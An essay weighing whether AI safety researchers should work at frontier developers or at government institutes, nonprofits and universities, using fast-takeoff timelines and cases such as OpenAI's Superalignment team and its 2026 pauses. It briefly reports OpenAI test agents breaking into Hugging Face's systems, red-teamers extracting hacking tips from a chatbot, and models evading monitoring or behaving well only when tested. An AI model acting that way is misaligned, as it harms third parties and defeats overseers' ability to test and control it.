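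This is one former employee's account, and the companies have had some contact. An OpenAI executive said in September that his company had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Anthropic's distrust could also be justified even if the company has a motive for it. But if Zarkesh is right about the motive, its staff's opinions of rivals are weak evidence, and a researcher deciding whether to join should also ask people elsewhere.

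### Shared limits instead of a lead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a cooperative alternative in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He would base the limits on *perplexity* and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its logarithm is the same thing as pretraining loss:

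log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × sum of log *p* over *N* tokens

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further abilities, which nobody can yet name, to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks AI could start making rapid advances in pretraining methods as soon as 2027, too fast for monitoring to keep up. Altman backed the proposal, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

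Under such an agreement, the leader would reach the limit first and wait there while the others caught up. It would lose its lead, but nobody could overtake it as long as every company obeyed, so the wait could last as long as the safety work required. If a company broke the agreement after the others had caught up, though, the former leader would no longer have a lead to give it time for safety work.

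Kaplan's reply was mainly about the measurement. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curves, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't dismiss everything its rivals do. But he said a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, before its more capable model o3, with a loss of 0.902. Developers could also get around the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals. He preferred to combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

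Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses gains after pretraining and had asked for other measurements too. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought perplexity was still a much better basis for limits than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. The two chief scientists therefore disagree more about what to measure than about whether developers need common rules.

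The strongest reply from those who defend having a lead is that companies may never agree to slow down, or may not keep to an agreement. Altman told his staff in September that some companies might refuse to slow down. Amodei has said that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company with a lead can slow down without anyone else's agreement, but it must still be ahead when the takeoff begins, and another company could overtake it before then.

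But a lead can't provide as much time as Amodei wants. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. Rivals are usually no more than a few months behind, so a leader that waited a year alone would almost certainly lose its place. A delay that long would require its rivals to wait too.

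## The case for refusing to work at frontier developers

If safety research can get enough time only through a pause that binds every company, a researcher might push for such a pause and refuse to help any company in the race. Joe Rogero advises this in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, a June 2025 essay. Rogero, a former reliability engineer, works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to developing AI more capable than people. When software engineers ask him whether they should work for a frontier developer, he always says no, and he gives the same answer to people who would do only safety research there.

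### No workable plan

Rogero believes that no developer has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people. He argues that aligning a superintelligence would take far more work than building one, and that companies put most of their resources into building it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has conceded much of this. He wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

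Rogero doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much, even if she joins to help make the missing plan, because companies under pressure to advance will use whatever part of her work makes models more capable. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that came out of safety research and made chatbots marketable. In comments elsewhere, he supports many kinds of alignment research, including most work on understanding what happens inside models.

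One commenter on the essay replied that she wouldn't need to improve the odds by much. If a developer had a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. Another commenter answered that she would still do net harm if she sped the company up and thereby cut nonprofit researchers' chance of solving the problem by as little as 0.0025 percentage points. That figure assumes that nonprofits have an 80% chance if they get enough time. It also fits a model in which success by either group is enough and the two chances are independent:

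overall chance = 1 − (1 − developer's chance) × (1 − nonprofits' chance)

The extra 0.01 points at the developer matter only in the 20% of cases where nonprofits fail, so they add 0.002 points overall. A loss of 0.0025 points at the nonprofits matters in the 80% of cases where the developer fails, so it subtracts 0.002 points and cancels the gain.

The result depends heavily on giving nonprofits an 80% chance. If they had only a 10% chance, the new researcher could reduce it by about 0.011 points before she did net harm, more than four times as much as at 80%. A low figure is more plausible if a fast takeoff happens soon, because nonprofits would have little time.

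### Remmelt Ellen on harmful safety work

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, goes further than Rogero. He argues that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good, for four reasons:

- They can't invent general safety methods as fast as engineers make models more complex and connect them to the outside world.
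- Their methods help the company sell more capable products, and their findings about dangerous abilities can give other researchers ideas.
- Managers facing competition can order them to do other work, or fire them.
- Their presence helps the company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

Ellen gives examples but doesn't measure any of these effects. A fast takeoff would strengthen his point about keeping up, since models would change even faster. Recruitment and lobbying would matter less once the takeoff had begun, but by then they might already have helped the company reach it sooner.

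A commenter replied that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will look just as responsible. Ellen answered that the commenter was treating the choice as purely individual. He argued that if 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists jobs at developers, stopped recommending those jobs, a whole community might see a need to restrict the companies' work. 80,000 Hours disagreed, and said that even a non-safety job at a developer could be the best step for some of its readers. Koehler (2024) later gave the organization's overall view as "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*

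Rogero points out that anyone who argues "better me than someone else" has to assume that she would advance capabilities no more than her replacement and improve safety more. Someone who does only safety research could meet both conditions more easily than the software engineers he was advising.

### An insider who raises the alarm

Rogero has more sympathy for the argument that someone inside a company could warn outsiders that a takeoff has begun, which they may not notice as companies keep more of their models secret. He agrees that somebody should be able to give this warning, but has three objections to joining a company to do so.

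His first objection is that companies fear leaks, so they will reserve key information for senior staff and tighten access as the stakes rise. Some employees already say privately that they will go public if they see an imminent danger, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do. A fast takeoff makes this objection stronger for newcomers, who would have no time to become senior. But it gives senior staff no reason to leave. Axios reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, the people with the best access may also be the most willing to speak. A junior employee might also notice a takeoff without seeing secret documents, if models suddenly took over most of her work.

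Rogero also argues that an insider can raise the alarm only once. The law might stop the company from firing the insider, but managers would probably keep her away from sensitive research afterwards. She therefore has to choose carefully when to speak, and may wait too long.

In a fast takeoff, the insider has less reason to save her warning, because she would lose weeks of access by speaking out rather than years. Waiting also becomes more dangerous. In the earlier hypothetical timetable with a three-month window, an outsider who received her findings immediately had 21 days to spare, so he would act too late if she waited more than three weeks for better evidence. With a two-week window, even an immediate warning would fail unless someone had prepared the response in advance.

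Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic partly tests this objection. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Hubinger and Marks backed much of what he said while still working for Anthropic, so insiders can sometimes warn the public without resigning first.

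Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier developers since 2023. One reason to have more insiders is that each may get only one chance to protest publicly. Insiders can also speak together, as they did in July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

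The journalist Ian Krietzberg observed that Coxon did not disclose non-public information about either company (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*), so none of this shows what happens to someone who reveals secrets.

Rogero's remaining objection is that a warning needs clear evidence, and he doubts there will be a single tipping point. An insider may already find the evidence alarming but hold out for something more obvious because she can't tell what would convince a politician. Forlini criticizes Coxon for offering no proof and for not naming a project that someone could shut down or a law that would help.

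Coxon's warning was vague, but politicians responded quickly. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Still, regulators can't stop a dangerous model if nobody tells them which one it is. Other insiders also can't count on reaching as many people. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the public had turned against data centers by the time Coxon posted.

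A fast takeoff might produce clearer evidence than gradual progress. If company records showed that a model did a tenth of the research in March and nearly all of it in April, the change would be easy to explain to outsiders. They would still need time to check the records, and the company could dispute what the records meant.

Commenters on Ellen's post also disagreed about when insiders should speak out. One thought they should wait until a company has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because earlier models were not an existential danger. Ellen replied that waiting would leave almost no margin for safety. He wanted insiders to expose present wrongdoing, such as illegal use of copyrighted data, to help people sue the companies. If takeoff is fast, he is right that warnings should come early. But lawsuits are slow,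 so they would help only if they began long before takeoff.

Rogero accepts some insiders. In an earlier comment, he imagined one well-placed whistleblower warning of an obvious and immediate threat, perhaps a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. He also favored having at least a few competent, safety-conscious people at major developers in case the companies became more secretive, though probably not one more researcher at Anthropic. This is close to Shlegeris's case for having ten people on the inside.

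### Holly Elmore on corruption

Safety researchers inside an AI company will raise the alarm only if they are still worried, and Holly Elmore expects that they won't be. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to halt frontier AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argues that one person who joins a company of a thousand can't change it, and that money, prestige and colleagues will change that person instead. Elmore favored placing safety researchers at OpenAI in 2016, but changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the product became extremely valuable and companies were clearly racing.

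Elmore thinks the worst effect is that people stay silent, some because they are bound by confidentiality agreements, others because they hope a developer will hire them, and many because they defer to friends who work at one. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that corruption did not seem inevitable, given his impression of people at these companies. He also thought that working at a developer could give someone more expertise and a better platform for talking about the dangers.

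Another reader, Jason, took no side on whether to join but suspected that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. He suggested that anyone who joins spend much less than they earn, keep friends outside the company and say publicly what would make them quit.

Coxon's resignation is evidence against the claim that corruption is inevitable. After three years at two developers, he resigned two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But people who gradually stop worrying are harder to count than people who speak out. A fast takeoff would make an insider's bias more dangerous, since outsiders would have little time to correct it. It might also happen before the company had much influence on a recent recruit.

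### Is taking part wrong in itself?

Rogero and Ellen argue mainly from consequences, so they should change their advice if they learn that joining reduces the risk. One could instead believe that it is wrong to help build a technology that might kill everyone, whatever effect one's own work has. Elmore often writes as if she believes this. She compares safety staff to a supervillain's henchmen, and when Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic she called him a "sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. A commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* described a narrower objection, to people who take a developer's salary while putting the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% or more. Carlsmith has said that this description fits him.

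If working at a frontier developer is wrong in itself, it is wrong however fast takeoff is. But defenders of this view have to explain why someone whose job is to prevent a harm shares the blame for it. A doctor who treats prisoners in an abusive prison is paid by the prison, but she isn't obviously taking part in the abuse. She might share the blame if the prison could not stay open without her, but that argument depends on the consequences of her working there.

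Elmore also argues that quitting would help the safety movement. If worried employees left en masse, Elmore said, almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement outside them would become clearer and less impotent.

### Someone has to use the research

The strongest reply to Rogero came from a commenter on his essay, who asked how anyone would align AI if the leading developers had no alignment researchers. The commenter argued that outside research is wasted unless someone at those companies understands and applies it.

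Rogero answered that capabilities researchers could apply published work themselves. If outsiders wrote what he called a "Manual of Flawless Alignment", a developer could probably use it without any dedicated alignment researchers, though some companies would cut corners. He also thought that if Anthropic delayed a model for long, even on its own researchers' advice, it would fall behind and lose its investors.

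Anthropic moved capabilities staff to safety work in November 2026, which fits the first part of this answer. Its pretraining delay suggests that it can wait for weeks, which is consistent with Rogero's doubt about longer delays.

The weak point is that nobody has a manual. Existing methods are imperfect and may fail on a new model in ways their inventors never saw. Someone inside the developer has to notice these failures and adapt the methods, and a two-week window is too short to learn the field first. Each developer therefore needs some people who already know the outside research well. A small team might be enough, and Rogero accepts that a few such people could be useful.

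### What refusers would do instead

Rogero thinks the most urgent and neglected work is in policy and technical governance, where people can prepare detailed proposals for when politicians are ready to act. He suggests working at MIRI, the research organization RAND or a government AI institute, or, for people who prefer technical work, at groups such as METR and Redwood Research. He would avoid any organization explicitly trying to build AGI. His advice still allows some contact with such organizations, since METR has studied Anthropic from within.

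PauseAI US is stricter and does not work with developers, because it fears being captured by them. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, Rogero (2026) describes how its volunteers lobbied Congress for a global treaty halting frontier AI development. An organizer had scheduled meetings for at least sixty people. Rogero was impressed, though he found it hard to tell how well the meetings had gone.

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau ask less of people who have joined a developer to make AI safer. They want those who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so publicly. One reader objected that this assumes a ban is the best plan.

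Governments are very unlikely to negotiate a treaty during a six-week takeoff, so the refusers' main plan has to work beforehand, by preventing or delaying the takeoff. Elmore thinks this is more feasible than solving alignment, and cites past nonproliferation treaties. Cotton-Barratt expects a pause to be harder to achieve than any of those treaties, because AI has huge economic as well as military value. A critic of PauseAI, replying to Rogero's conference report, argued that only an international agreement could stop AGI. In the critic's view, individuals who withdraw can only slow it down, because many developers see no risk and cheaper computing will help them continue.

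Some of the refusers' work could still help if a takeoff began without a treaty. A government with a draft emergency order might decide in days instead of weeks. But it would first have to learn that the takeoff had begun, probably from an insider unless the law already required companies to report it.

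## The case for keeping safety expertise in universities, government and independent groups

A government can use a draft emergency order only if its officials can tell when to issue it. They need someone to explain what a new model can do, whether the developer's account of it is true, and how much time they have. Some people in AI safety want that person to work outside the developers, and want government, nonprofits and universities to have enough specialists to act on their own knowledge. Rogero mostly objects to safety researchers working inside the companies, but these people don't, and several of them used to work there.

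### What outsiders can do that employees can't

The AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the British government, tests models from many companies, whereas a developer's employee normally works only on that developer's models. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team, whose members imitate attackers, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team gives its results to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back. A tester who works with more than one company can also check whether a weakness in one company's model exists in another's. The institute gives away many of its testing tools, so other researchers can run similar tests.

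Outsiders also don't have to guess which company will lead. A researcher who joins one developer loses much of her influence if another reaches the takeoff first, and changing employers could take longer than the takeoff. A government tester can test the models of whichever company is ahead, if it gives her access. Anthropic allowed only one non-American government body, the British institute, to test Mythos, so testers from other governments outside the United States could not examine the model.

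People may also find outsiders easier to believe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes commentators who think developers talk about extinction to promote their products, distract from present harms or get their smaller rivals banned. He first replies that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander could not give this reply if every expert worked for a developer.

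Coxon's resignation showed that the public will listen to an insider too, at least one who has just left. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi noted that people still employed at the companies speak less freely, mostly because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission. Outsiders have less to gain from exaggerating their warnings, but they have usually seen less.

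A field with several kinds of employer may also be less likely to make one big mistake together. Researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said the field's mistakes included supporting the leading companies and so encouraging a race, too little independent thought, and a long neglect of policy. They also mentioned campaigning for an unhelpful pause, so they did not all blame closeness to the companies. The sample was not representative, and nobody from MIRI was available to take part. Researchers at separate organizations can still copy each other's errors, but they don't all answer to the same managers or own shares in the same company.

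### Why governments can't recruit experts during a takeoff

In the weeks after Coxon resigned, Nate Soares of MIRI went to Washington to meet one member of Congress. About six members came by, according to an Intelligencer report that thezvi quotes, and they asked basic questions such as "How much time do we have?" They could start with the basics because no takeoff was under way. During a six-week takeoff, a legislator would need an adviser who already knew the answers or knew which company to ask.

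Such advisers take a long time to recruit. Britain's AI Security Institute, announced in November 2023, had a little over 30 technical staff at one early stage and now puts the number at more than 100. If hiring the first hundred took 30 months, the institute added just over three people a month. At that rate, a government that started from nothing on the first day of a six-week takeoff would have about five specialists by the end.

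A government that waited for a fast takeoff to begin before hiring safety researchers might get very few, because developers would want the same people most urgently in those weeks and could offer far more money. The new staff would also arrive without testing software, computers or an agreement that let them see the company's models, and the ministers they advised would not yet know whether their judgment was good. A government has to put all of this in place beforehand. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made this case in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that Britain was building scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

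Britain has since committed more people and money to AI security. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and already the prime minister's AI adviser, also became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The October budget gave the institute an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. That is nearly twice its annual funding of £66 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) go rogue.

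### Where safety researchers work now

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published the most widely quoted count of company safety staff on March 18, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The developers had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work.

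Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column reprinted in Mint. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so by that count safety staff made up at most about 3.4%. The total could be too high because Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people who report bugs for rewards, and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, many of whom do not work on catastrophic risk. It could also be too low because people with vague job titles or no public profile are easy to miss.

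OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Glass.ai put Anthropic's safety staff at 119, which the company said "materially understates" the number whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. If 119 was right in March, the staff transfers Anthropic announced in November would alone more than double it.

A wider estimate covers companies, nonprofits and university centers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the field at the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical AI safety and 500 in other safety work, such as governance, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. For organizations that also do other things, the author guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety, and he agreed that some guesses may have been too high. A reader pointed out that the count of non-technical staff included Google DeepMind but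 left out the other frontier developers.

Subtracting Olson's 373 from these 1,100 would leave about two thirds of the field outside the four companies. But the two counts define safety work differently and come from different years, so the true share could easily be half or three quarters.

Government teams are small. The Star reported in May that the British institute had roughly 100 employees in total, slightly fewer than the institute's own count of its technical staff alone. The newspaper put the budget of the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at about $10 million for the year. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that budget would cover 40 people and nothing else. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes.

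A few departures therefore matter much more to a government than a few arrivals matter to the companies. If ten people left the British institute for frontier developers, the institute would lose about a tenth of its staff, while the developers would add less than 3% to the 373 that Glass.ai found.

### What each place offers

| | Frontier developer | AI Security Institute | Independent nonprofit | University |
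|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Some packages are worth millions of dollars | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders | Varies with donors | Varies with grants and pay scales |
| **Computing power** | Most, but managers decide who gets it | Priority on public supercomputers | What donors or developers provide | Grants and shared machines |
| **Model access** | Newest models, if the job requires them | Some models before release, by agreement | By agreement, as with METR | Mostly public models |
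| **Freedom to publish** | With the company's permission | Partial, since much research stays private | Free, except for what it agrees to withhold | Usually free |
| **Legal power over developers** | None, but managers can stop their own models | None, but it advises ministers directly | None | None |

The pay gap is largest for people whom a frontier developer also wants to hire. The top of the British scale is about $195,000, less than a tenth of a $2 million package. The Star reports that many employees gave up multimillion-dollar offers for what some called a government "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, who cofounded and now chairs the institute, also sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

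Nonprofits can pay much less than technology companies. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, at a third of the salary, or about $65,000. He is only one person, and a fellowship is a junior post, but a safety post at a frontier developer might have paid even more than the ordinary engineering job he turned down.

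Access to computing power differs among the outside bodies, as well as between them and the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, while university researchers depend much more on grants. The institute says it can raise over £15 million for outside research, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects. Divided equally, £15 million would give each project £250,000. If an advanced chip costs £2 an hour to rent, that would keep 14 chips running for a year, with nothing left for salaries. This is enough for many experiments on small or public models, but not for training anything close to a frontier model.

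Working at a company with far more chips helps safety researchers only if managers let them use those chips. OpenAI publicly promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and several senior members left after the team reportedly didn't get it.

Accounts differ on how much access Britain's AI Security Institute has to the companies. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods and safeguards but withhold the details of training. A tester who sees only the finished model can find out what it does but will have more trouble explaining why. Explanations matter if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

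Safety experts lose little by working outside the AI developers if they write laws, compare companies or develop methods that work on public models. They lose most if they run the same experiments as a developer's own safety team, but with older models and fewer chips.

### 80,000 Hours' advice

Because of such differences, 80,000 Hours does not give readers a single answer on whether to work at a frontier developer. Koehler bases the advice partly on three surveys of people with relevant expertise. The organization published the advice in June 2023 and last updated it substantially in August 2024. Changes since then have been small, such as using newer names for the government institutes, and the page still describes which companies led in the summer of 2024.

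The advice depends first on the role. Koehler considers some jobs in technical safety, governance, company safety policy and information security among the best available for reducing risk. Most other jobs at these companies, from training larger models to sales, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. Koehler advises against taking those jobs unless people trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them.

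Companies also differ in how responsible they are. Koehler suggests judging them more by costly actions, such as large spending on safety, than by public statements or the opinions of employees, who mostly work there because they believe in the company. The choice of company matters less for some jobs. Protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful at any developer, but doing public relations for a careless one is not.

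The right person for a job at a leading AI developer understands the risks well, resists social pressure and could afford to quit. Koehler rejects the common argument that harmful work doesn't matter because someone else would do it anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she would do more harm than her replacement.

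The page lists these alternatives, which it thinks could be as good or better in some circumstances:

- government bodies, especially CAISI and the British institute
- think tanks such as RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and CSET
- nonprofit research groups such as METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI
- academic groups, including those at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Berkeley
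- AI companies whose products don't bring the most powerful AI closer

The advice was not written for a fast takeoff. It says that companies might build highly general AI in the next few decades, and it gives a lot of weight to *career capital*, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that a job provides for later ones. Leung herself led a governance team at OpenAI before she joined the British government. Someone who starts at a developer today can follow the same path only if a takeoff is still some years away. If it begins next year, they will probably still be in the same job, so they should choose an employer for what they could do there within months.

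### Whether slow institutions would be bystanders

Many people inside government share the main worry about this plan, which is that governments move too slowly. Leung has said that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments keeps her up at night. Even a well-staffed institute may learn about a takeoff too late, and the British institute has no power to make a company stop.

The delay can be large, as it was with Mythos. The British institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is fast for a government. But Anthropic's staff had been using the model for at least six weeks before the announcement, so at least 48 days passed between the first internal use and the institute's public findings. The institute may have warned ministers privately before then, but public findings that took 48 days would come far too late if takeoff lasted two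 weeks. They would leave some time if it lasted three months.

Defenders of government expertise can point to events in Britain at the end of November 2026. On Saturday, November 28, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He had also been talking to the AI Security Institute. The government published the institute's letter to him, which is dated the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

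The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that AI's ability to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. On Monday, Burnham repeated this conclusion to a parliamentary committee, had the letter published, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and called for an international agreement.

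Within three days, the head of a government had received specialists' advice and publicly acted on it. A university researcher who had noticed the same danger would have been very unlikely to get calls with the leaders of two frontier developers that weekend. But Burnham responded quickly partly because of months of public alarm and a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. A warning about a model nobody had heard of might not prompt a prime minister to act so fast.

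His actions were also mild. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but did not order any changes. He hopes that the G20, a group of major economies, will reach an agreement while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, and he admitted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit that November. To stop a model within days, a government would need either an existing law that allowed it or a company willing to cooperate.

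The earlier hypothetical timetable shows how much preparation could help. In it, an ordinary outsider needed 103 days, 45 of them to detect the danger. After the same 45 days, a government institute that already had an access agreement, trained staff and a minister who would take its calls might need one day for access, seven for analysis and three for a decision. It would then finish on day 56, well within a three-month window.

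Most of those 56 days pass before the institute learns that anything has happened, and hiring more specialists does little to shorten that delay. If companies had to report a new internal model within two weeks, the institute would finish on day 25. If the whole window were only two weeks, the institute would have to hear about the model within three days, almost as soon as the developer's own safety staff.

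## Whether insiders have had the power to change decisions

An insider who hears about a dangerous model on its second day has an advantage over a government institute that hears about it weeks later, but only if the company acts on what she says. Several disputes at frontier developers since 2023 give some idea of how much companies listen to their safety staff.

A company that slows down often has more than one reason. Safety staff may have persuaded its managers, but the managers may also have feared lawsuits or bad publicity, or the chief executive may have wanted to slow down anyway. The best evidence of staff power would be a decision that safety staff had asked for, managers had resisted, and nobody outside the company was demanding.

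### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a cofounder, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI's promise did not cover chips it acquired later. If its computing power grew tenfold, the team's promised share would fall to 2% of the total, less than the 3% that Shlegeris imagined for his ten people.

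The team apparently never received its share. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* magazine reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received close to 20%.

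If these accounts are right, safety staff made a specific request for chips and managers refused it. The team had a public promise and a founder led it, but it could not make anyone provide the chips. Ten people with little political capital would be in a weaker position, which makes Rohin's estimate of 0.3% look more realistic than 3%.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors could remove the chief executive without asking investors or employees. Sutskever and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, were two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him.

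It is unclear how much Altman's dismissal had to do with safety. The directors said that he had not been consistently candid with them. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, wrote that the board had not removed him over a specific disagreement about safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors may have doubted that they could oversee its safety work.

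More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Some employees were loyal to Altman, and some feared the company would collapse. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

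Employees were therefore able to defeat the people with the most formal power over the company, because nearly all employees acted together and another employer was ready to hire them at once. Safety researchers are too few to do the same alone. If Glass.ai's count is right, they make up less than 4% of the workforce at the four companies it studied. They need support from other employees, and in 2023 most of those employees supported the chief executive.

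### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on August 28.

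Many of OpenAI's researchers apparently wanted more caution, but the evidence is indirect. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said researchers were very concerned because the problem seemed more widespread than they had first thought (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two other people who had led safety work had recently left. Axios gives no reasons for their departures, and neither Shipper nor Freedman works at OpenAI.

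Altman said that OpenAI had always intended to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. Forkast quotes him telling TIME that safety was "more important than any company's momentum". OpenAI also had reasons to act that did not depend on its safety staff. Its agents had attacked another company, which could expose OpenAI to lawsuits, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Safety staff may have influenced the pause, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it would not have paused without them.

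A written rule may have helped staff who wanted a pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its new model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Staff could cite the published rule, and managers who refused a pause would have had to ignore it openly. But OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under tighter security, and it is now rewriting the framework.

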